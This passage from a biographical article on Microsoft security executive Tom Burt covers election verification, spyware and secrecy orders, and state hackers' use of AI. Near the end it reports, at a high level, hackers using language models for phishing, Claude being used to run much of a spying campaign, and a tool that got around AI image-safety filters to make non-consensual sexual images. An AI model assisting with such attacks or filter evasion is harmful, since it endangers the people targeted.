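A voter who suspects that the machine encrypted the wrong choice can challenge it. After the machine prints the code, the voter cancels the ballot and votes again, and later sees the cancelled ballot decrypted. A rigged machine can't predict which ballots people will challenge. If voters challenge one ballot in 20 at random, a machine that alters 100 votes has less than a 1% chance of going undetected. Burt said in an interview carried by KVIA that it would be foolish to assume that nobody can hack the machines, so the aim is to make hacking them "pointless".

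### The ElectionGuard trials

ElectionGuard's first live trial took place in Fulton, Wisconsin, in February 2020. Officials counted the paper ballots by hand, and Microsoft (2020) reported that the hand count matched both electronic counts. But nobody had written an independent verifier, according to ElectionGuard's website. The trial therefore showed that the software could count correctly, but it did not test the independent verification that Microsoft had promised.

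Later in 2020, Inyo County, California, used ElectionGuard in an audit. House Democrats also used it that year to elect some of their leaders remotely, although Microsoft had said it did not design the software for internet voting.

The next public election to use ElectionGuard was in Preston, Idaho, in November 2022. About half the voters at one polling place chose to use it, casting 111 ballots, and the research organisation MITRE confirmed the result with its own verifier. *End-to-End Verifiability in Real-World Elections*, a paper by Microsoft and its partners, reported that ElectionGuard "significantly improved" voters' confidence. The evidence was mostly short conversations with people leaving the polling place, and only seven people completed the follow-up survey.

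ElectionGuard had a larger test in November 2023, when all 962 people who voted in person in College Park, Maryland, used it. Quesenbery, Baumeister and colleagues found that 43% of the voters they interviewed planned to use their codes (*ElectionGuard in College Park City Elections in 2023*, 2024). The website recorded 52 successful lookups by QR code and between 100 and 400 by typing. Even if every lookup came from a different person, fewer than half the voters checked. In a survey of about 230 residents, Kropf and Mikkelsen found that 49% had more confidence because of ElectionGuard and 36% felt no different (*ElectionGuard 2023 Trial in College Park, Maryland*, 2024). People who chose to answer a survey about voting may not be typical, and those who felt more confident may not have used their codes.

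The technical results were mixed. The developers stopped work on the software before finishing it to meet the election date. According to ElectionGuard (2023), a verifier therefore could not check whether every ballot kept to the voting limits, the first of the two holes in the three-ballot example. MITRE's verifier also reported an error on election night. The team traced it to a difference in how the verifier and the voting software handled one formula, and changed the verifier because it could no longer change the voting software. The election then passed the remaining checks. The developers were admirably open about these problems, but independent verification should not work this way.

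Burt told Congress in 2019 that the technology was ready for "widespread public use". Four years later, the College Park version came with a warning not to use it in any other election. According to *Publicly-verifiable elections*, by Easterbrook and Benaloh, Microsoft passed the project to an initiative of the Council of State Governments in July 2023, and Benaloh has since reported its use in at least five states.

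Wisconsin Election Integrity's *The Election Guard we need isn’t one that Microsoft can provide* pointed out that election officials are not prepared to act on a warning, a problem that even a perfect version of ElectionGuard would not solve. A verifier can show that a count is wrong, but someone still has to decide whether to recount the ballots or hold the election again.

### Rules for governments and spyware sellers

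Burt's team also promoted the Digital Geneva Convention, a treaty Brad Smith had proposed in February 2017. Under it, governments would agree not to attack civilian technology in peacetime and would report software flaws to the manufacturers instead of hoarding them. An independent body would investigate who was behind major attacks. Burt argued in 2019 that such rules were needed because ransomware gangs attacking American cities increasingly used tools that governments had developed.

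No treaty followed, and the closest thing Burt could point to was the 2018 Paris Call, a voluntary declaration of nine principles, including one against foreign interference in elections. By September 2019, 67 countries and 358 companies had signed it. The United States had not, nor had Russia, Iran and North Korea, the main sources of the attacks Burt described to Congress. Shared rules may help countries agree on sanctions after an attack, but they do little to stop a government that never accepted them.

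In December 2020 Burt took up the issue of companies that sell hacking tools to governments. WhatsApp had sued the Israeli firm NSO Group, alleging that it used its Pegasus spyware to get into more than 1,400 devices. The spyware could infect a phone through a WhatsApp call even if the owner didn't answer. NSO argued that it should share the legal immunity of its government customers. Microsoft, Google, Cisco and others filed a brief opposing this. Microsoft's *Cyber mercenaries don't deserve immunity* (2020), which GeekWire attributes to Burt, gave three reasons for opposing immunity.

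One argument was that the tools are more likely to leak when there are more sellers. Another was that sellers profit from keeping software flaws secret, whereas governments have to consider diplomatic relations and their own citizens, and some report flaws so that manufacturers can fix them. The last was that buyers use the tools against journalists and dissidents. The research group Citizen Lab had just reported that hackers had used Pegasus on 36 phones belonging to people at Al Jazeera.

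The evidence about leaks was weaker than Burt suggested. His most dramatic examples, the WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks, involved tools that had leaked from a government rather than a company. The 2015 hack of Hacking Team, an Italian spyware seller, supports him better. But his conclusion was modest, since refusing immunity would only let people sue a company that broke the law and would not ban spyware. An appeals court rejected NSO's immunity claim in November 2021.

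### The secrecy orders testimony

On June 30, 2021, Burt appeared before the House Judiciary Committee again, this time to criticise the US government. News reports had revealed that the Justice Department had secretly sought records of journalists, members of Congress and their staff. Microsoft had received a subpoena for a congressional staffer's account in 2017. The company learned whose account it was only after the secrecy order ended and it could notify the staffer.

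Investigators who wanted someone's letters used to search the person's home or office, so the person usually knew. Now they can go to the company that stores the emails and ask a judge to forbid the company to tell the customer. In *The need for legislative reform on secrecy orders*, Burt said that federal agencies had served Microsoft with between 2,400 and 3,500 such orders a year since 2016, or seven to ten a day. These made up a quarter to a third of all the federal legal demands it received. He said many contained only standard wording, with no facts about the case.

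Burt asked Congress to limit secrecy orders rather than abolish them. Each order would last for a period such as 90 days, renewable if prosecutors gave specific reasons, and the government would have to notify the target afterwards. Judges would have to write down the facts that justified secrecy, apply the strict First Amendment test for restrictions on speech, and consider whether someone at the target's employer could safely be told. He also wanted more public information about the orders and a clear right for companies to challenge them.

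The government argues for secrecy because of what suspects may do if they find out. The law allows it when a warning could endanger someone's life, let a suspect flee, lead to the destruction of evidence or the intimidation of witnesses, or otherwise seriously harm an investigation. The Justice Department's template also lists the risk that a suspect could alert accomplices. These are serious reasons, though the concern about destroyed evidence is weaker for emails that Microsoft already holds, because investigators can require a provider to preserve a copy, than for evidence kept elsewhere, where it remains strong.

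The House Judiciary Committee heard no Justice Department witness, so Burt faced little opposition. The hardest question recorded in its *Secrecy Orders and Prosecuting Leaks* (2022) came from Congressman Andy Biggs, who thought Burt's proposal too weak. Biggs asked why secrecy should last 90 days for data when the limit for a secret physical search was 30. Burt replied that any reasonable period would do. His main concern was orders with no end date. Microsoft still received hundreds of these a year, despite a 2017 Justice Department policy against them.

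Burt made a shaky comparison when he said that Microsoft alone received more secrecy orders each year than the total number of secret physical search warrants that federal judges approved nationwide in 2010. Secrecy orders can also cover requests for basic account records, which reveal much less than a search of someone's office. He also objected to judges hearing only one side, although the DCU got its own orders against hackers that way. But the DCU's cases usually stayed secret for much less time, because the secrecy ended once Microsoft had seized the domains.

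The House passed a bill to tighten the rules in June 2022, but the Senate did not take it up.

### Ukraine

In January 2022 Microsoft found destructive malware on Ukrainian networks. It warned the government and set up a secure line to Ukraine's cyber officials, which it used to share threat intelligence around the clock. Hours before the invasion on February 24, it found another destructive program, which it named FoxBlade, and updated its antivirus software to block it. Burt contacted Anne Neuberger, a senior White House cyber official, who asked Microsoft to share the details with Poland, the Baltic states and other European countries. Private companies were useful because they had access to the systems under attack, and Michigan Public (2022) noted that they might have a more complete picture than the US government.

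On April 27, Microsoft reported that at least six groups aligned with Russia had carried out 237 operations against Ukraine. It also found that nearly 40 destructive attacks between February 23 and April 8 had permanently destroyed files on hundreds of systems (quoted in Schneier, 2022, *Microsoft Issues Report of Russian Cyberattacks against Ukraine*). Burt wrote that the cyberattacks appeared "strongly correlated and sometimes directly timed" with military operations (quoted in *Russia uses cyberattacks in hybrid war approach*, Washington Examiner).

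He did not give enough evidence for this claim. Russia was attacking Ukraine every day, so many cyberattacks would have happened close to a military strike by chance. To show a connection, Microsoft would have had to compare places and days with and without strikes. The company acknowledged that it did not know whether the hackers and the army had a common plan or just the same goals, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Microsoft* (2022). Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace concluded that December that cyberattacks had added little to Russia's conventional firepower.

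Burt's later comments were bolder about the scale of the attacks but more careful about their effect. In *Digital Front Lines*, he called their scale and coordination "truly unprecedented", but acknowledged that Ukraine and its partners had blunted much of the potential impact. Both statements can be true, since Russia may have tried hard and achieved little. The second also credits Microsoft, which was one of the partners.

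### Microsoft's own security

The main objection to Burt's public role is that Microsoft warned the world about state-backed hackers while flaws in its own products helped them get in. *Microsoft Refused to Fix Flaw Years Before SolarWinds Hack* (Dudley and Burke, 2024) reports that Andrew Harris, then a Microsoft employee, found one such flaw after a 2016 break-in at a US technology company. It was in a Microsoft program that checked whether people had permission to log on to cloud services, and it let hackers pose as legitimate employees without setting off alarms. Harris said that colleagues agreed the flaw was serious but opposed a quick fix, and that Microsoft feared losing government business.

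Russian hackers later used the flaw in the SolarWinds campaign, which became public in December 2020. Their victims included the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal. Microsoft replied that its assessment of the flaw had gone through several reviews and matched the industry consensus. Another point in Microsoft's favor is that the hackers first had to get into a victim's network by some other route, often through an infected update of SolarWinds' software. But that only partly answers Harris, whose concern was how much intruders could reach once inside.

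In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login credentials and read the email of senior US officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and private experts that studied major incidents, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Smith told Congress that June that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every issue in the board's report.

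No known evidence links Burt to the handling of Harris's warning or the stolen key. Engineering teams built and maintained the products, but CST was responsible for making sure those products followed Microsoft's internal security policies, so the failures were not wholly outside his organisation's work.

They also weaken a claim he made to Congress. In his 2021 testimony on secrecy orders, six months after the SolarWinds campaign became public, he said the cloud was "much more secure than any internet connected computer" in a home, business or organisation. That may be true for most customers most of the time, because few of them can defend a server as well as Microsoft can. But a single breach of a cloud provider can expose many customers at once, as it did when hackers with Microsoft's key got into the email of 22 organisations.

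## AI misuse and the end of Burt's tenure, 2023 onward

Microsoft had tracked state-backed groups for years, so when those groups began using AI, it already knew much of the infrastructure to watch. In October 2023, Burt wrote in his introduction to the company's yearly Digital Defense Report on cyber threats that attackers would "undoubtedly" use AI to refine phishing messages and develop malware, but that AI would also be "a critical component of successful defense" (Microsoft, 2023).

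Burt's forecast about attackers was safe, but he made a bolder one about defenders, predicting that AI-powered defence would "help reverse the tide of cyberattacks" in the coming years. His only example was Ukraine, where he said Microsoft had seen "the first successful use of AI technology" against Russian cyberattacks. He didn't say which attacks the AI had stopped or whether older tools would have missed them. That reversal had not happened a year later, when he was still calling for action "so that attackers no longer have the advantage".

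### The February 2024 disclosure

On February 14, 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that five state-backed groups had used OpenAI's text-generating language models. Two of the groups had appeared in Microsoft's earlier lawsuits under names that Microsoft had since changed. The table combines details from Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024).

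| Group | Linked to | Main uses of the models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forest Blizzard (formerly Strontium) | Russian military intelligence | Research on satellites and radar; help with basic scripts (short programs that automate a task) |
| Emerald Sleet (formerly Thallium) | North Korea | Finding experts on North Korea; reading about known software flaws; drafting probable phishing messages |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran's Revolutionary Guard | Phishing emails; code for apps and websites; research on avoiding detection |
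| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Research on companies and security tools; scripts; translation |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Translating technical papers; questions about intelligence agencies and prominent people; fixing code |

Microsoft's analysts started from infrastructure they had already tied to the groups, then passed what they found to OpenAI, which closed the accounts. Microsoft also promised to act against such groups on its own AI services, to tell other AI companies when it saw a group using theirs, and to publish what it learned.

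Burt played down the novelty, telling Reuters, "We really saw them just using this technology like any other user" (Carrier Management, 2024). He added that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI had seen spies make any breakthroughs. OpenAI's tests had found that GPT-4, its best model at the time, gave hackers only limited help beyond what they could get from non-AI tools. Few people in the industry were surprised. "Of course bad actors are using large-language models," one executive said in *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use generative AI* (Bajak, 2024). China's embassy in Washington rejected the allegations as "groundless smears".

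The examples support Burt's description. Crimson Sandstorm asked a model to draft an email luring prominent feminists to a website the hackers had built. The hackers could have written the email themselves, though perhaps less fluently. Salmon Typhoon asked for code that looked malicious, and the model refused. A request like Crimson Sandstorm's is much harder for a model to refuse, because a phishing message can be identical to an honest invitation except for its sender and where its link goes.

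Burt could speak only about what Microsoft and OpenAI had seen. They would probably have missed a group that opened an account from an unfamiliar computer, and they could not have seen one that ran a downloadable model on its own machines. The most careful hackers were therefore the least likely to be detected. Burt and Bob Rotsted, who led threat intelligence at OpenAI, also declined to say how many accounts they had suspended or how much the groups had used them, so "early-stage" use could have meant a few dozen questions or many thousands.

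Microsoft banned the groups it tracked from using its AI products. Burt said that whether or not they had broken the law or the terms of service, "we don't want them to have access to this technology". The ban didn't cover Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which was a little odd given that Salmon Typhoon had used the models much like a search engine. Burt justified the distinction by saying AI was "both new and incredibly powerful". That is in some tension with his finding that the hackers had gained little from it, but the ban was a reasonable precaution, since Microsoft had no obligation to wait for a breakthrough before it stopped serving Russian military intelligence. Closing accounts was also far simpler than seizing domains, because Microsoft could do it without a judge's permission.

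Burt's assessment held up well at first. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that attackers were adding AI to their existing methods "rather than building new workflows around AI". The Washington Times (2025) quoted the same report as finding "no evidence of new tactics". A month later, however, Anthropic, a rival AI company, reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its model Claude to do 80 to 90% of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The hackers chose the targets and approved the main steps, and only a few of the break-ins succeeded.

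Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) reported in March that most malicious use of AI still consisted of producing text, code or media, with people choosing the targets. North Korean workers, for example, used AI to invent job applicants, put their own faces on stolen identity documents, disguise their accents in interviews, and do the work once hired. Another North Korean group used AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision, to build fake company websites and set up and test its attacks. Microsoft had not yet seen attackers use agents at scale. By October, Microsoft (2026) was reporting that agents were "beginning to automate more of the attack lifecycle". Burt's phrase "like any other user" was accurate for early 2024, but it is less reassuring now that ordinary users also have agents.

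### Deepfakes and the 2024 elections

AI also changed the election work that Burt had started in 2018. He joined the AI Elections Advisory Council, which Aspen Digital set up so that people from government, industry and civil society could share information during the US elections. The council had no authority over the companies. Aspen's profile of Burt describes his job at Microsoft but not what he contributed to the council.

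On February 16, 2024, two days after the disclosure about hackers, Microsoft and 19 other technology companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. It covered deepfakes of candidates and election officials, meaning AI-made audio, images or video that show them saying or doing things they did not, and AI-made content that misled voters about when, where or how to vote. The companies agreed to develop ways of tracing AI content and to look for deceptive material on their platforms, but the accord was voluntary and did not oblige them to remove what they found. Brad Smith, not Burt, presented it for Microsoft.

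In January 2024, a robocall imitating President Biden's voice urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. The call gave good reason to worry, because nobody knew how many similar fakes would follow or whether voters would believe them.

By October Burt was fairly calm about the AI content. Microsoft's *Escalating Cyber Threats Demand Stronger Global Defense and Cooperation*, the last blog post known to carry his name, appeared three weeks before the US election. It reported that groups linked to China favoured AI-made images in their influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion), while groups linked to Russia concentrated on audio. "So far, we have not observed this content being effective in swaying audiences," he wrote. He was more worried about the campaigns as a whole, and expected Russia and Iran to become more active before election day.

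Later research mostly supported his view of deepfakes. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world and found no deceptive intent in half of them. Some campaigns, for instance, had used it to translate speeches. They concluded that people could have produced the deceptive content in the other half cheaply without AI. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London found no evidence that AI-made disinformation had measurably changed the US result, but cautioned that this was largely because so little data existed on how such content affects voters.

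That caution applies to Burt's statement too. Microsoft can see whether a fake video has spread, but not whether it changed how viewers voted. Kapoor and Narayanan provide firmer support, because their argument doesn't depend on measuring persuasion. If ordinary editing software can achieve the same result, AI adds little to the danger of any one fake, although it could still make it cheaper to produce many of them.

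The same post warned about an older technique, homoglyph domains, which are web addresses that use lookalike characters to imitate real ones, such as a "1" in place of an "l". Microsoft was monitoring more than 10,000 of them. These were possible impersonations, not confirmed attacks, but they show how much of the threat to the 2024 election resembled the fake login pages that Strontium had built years earlier.

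### Six hundred million attacks a day

Burt's October post introduced the 2024 Digital Defense Report, which covered the year to June. Its most widely repeated figure was that Microsoft's customers faced more than 600 million attacks by criminals and states every day, "ranging from ransomware to phishing to identity attacks". An identity attack is an attempt to get into someone's account, usually by guessing or reusing a password.

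That list is misleading because Microsoft's headline figure, more than 600 million a day, is in practice a count of attempts on passwords. The full report gives the same total for identity attacks alone, and more than 99% of those targeted passwords. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Paints Grim Security Picture* reports that Microsoft found 775 million phishing emails carrying malware over the whole year, which is about 2.1 million a day, or roughly a third of 1% of the headline figure.

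Software makes most of these attempts at almost no cost, and nearly all of them fail. A criminal who tries one stolen password on a million accounts can add far more to the total than a spy who spends a month getting into one ministry, even though the spy has done much more. The figure doesn't show how many people lost control of an account, how much damage the attacks did or what share of them came from states.

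The trend is also hard to interpret. The 2023 report gave a rate of 4,000 blocked identity attacks a second, or about 346 million a day, so the number seems to have risen by almost three-quarters in a year. Attackers may well have become busier, but Microsoft could also have gained customers, detected more attempts or changed how it counted them. That makes the number a poor guide to whether the internet is becoming more dangerous, though it's useful for persuading people to turn on multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

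Microsoft reported 2.75 times as many ransomware attacks as the year before, but a threefold fall in attacks that reached the stage of encrypting the victim's files. Redmond Channel Partner interpreted the second figure as a fall in the success rate. If that is right, the number of successful attacks fell by only about 8%, because there were 2.75 times as many attempts at a third of the earlier success rate.

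Burt's other main theme was that states and criminal gangs were working together. In his introduction to the report he warned that they put everyone "at risk anywhere, anytime", since they attacked both chosen targets and whoever happened to be vulnerable. The post gave an example from each of three countries:

- Russia appeared to have outsourced some spying to criminals, and in June 2024 a suspected criminal group broke into at least 50 Ukrainian military devices.
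- Iranian state hackers stole data from an Israeli dating website and offered to remove people's profiles for a fee.
- A new North Korean group wrote its own ransomware and used it on aerospace and defence organisations after stealing their data.

Only the Russian case is evidence of collusion. The Iranian and North Korean hackers were behaving like criminals, which is a different problem because arresting gang members would not stop them.

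Burt ended the post by asking governments to impose consequences on the states behind attacks. He had spent years promoting international rules such as the Digital Geneva Convention, and now acknowledged that the existing rules "lack meaningful consequence for their violation". He didn't say which penalties would work against countries already under heavy sanctions.

### The lawsuit over stolen AI access

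In December 2024 the DCU applied its usual method to AI, suing ten unnamed people in the Virginia federal court where it had pursued Strontium and Trickbot. Microsoft made the case public on January 10, 2025, in a post by Steven Masada, one of the unit's lawyers.

The defendants allegedly collected stolen API keys, long codes that work like passwords and let a paying customer's software use Microsoft's AI services. They then allegedly built a tool that used the keys to generate images and get around the services' safety filters, and sold access to it. Microsoft later said that buyers had used the service to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Closing accounts, as in February 2024, would not have been enough, because the keys belonged to innocent customers and the sellers could replace any that Microsoft cancelled.

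So the DCU went after the business, and the court let it seize a website at the centre of the operation, as it had with hackers' domains. The seizure also helped investigators gather evidence. Members of the group began speculating online about who the defendants were, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. In February 2025 the company named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, a step that most of the DCU's earlier cases against state-backed groups had never reached.

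Microsoft's legal position was stronger than in many botnet cases. It had once needed to argue that malware on other people's computers damaged its trademarks. This time the defendants had allegedly broken into Microsoft's own service, so its computer intrusion claim was much more direct. The seizure could stop one seller, but it could not remove existing images or stop someone else from stealing more keys.

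### Burt's departure

It is unclear whether Burt still led Customer Security and Trust when the DCU filed that suit. He held the post in mid-October 2024, when the Digital Defense Report came out with his introduction. By April 23, 2025, a joint post on Microsoft's blog listed Amy Hogan-Burney as vice president for Customer Security and Trust. The blog's bylines can be misleading, but this one probably gives her title at the time, since her other posts list her under the higher rank of corporate vice president. Burt therefore left the job sometime in those six months, nearly 30 years after he joined the company.

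No public announcement of his departure or record of a later job has come to light, so it is unclear whether he retired, moved within Microsoft or left for something else. Hogan-Burney was an obvious successor. According to the Warsaw Security Forum, by 2023 she was already running the company's cybersecurity policy and digital diplomacy teams as well as the DCU.

She didn't sign the introduction to the 2026 Digital Defense Report. Mike Yeh, a vice president in Customer Security and Trust, wrote it with one other person. That alone doesn't show that he had replaced her. Yeh is also a deputy general counsel, the rank Burt held when he ran Microsoft's lawsuits.
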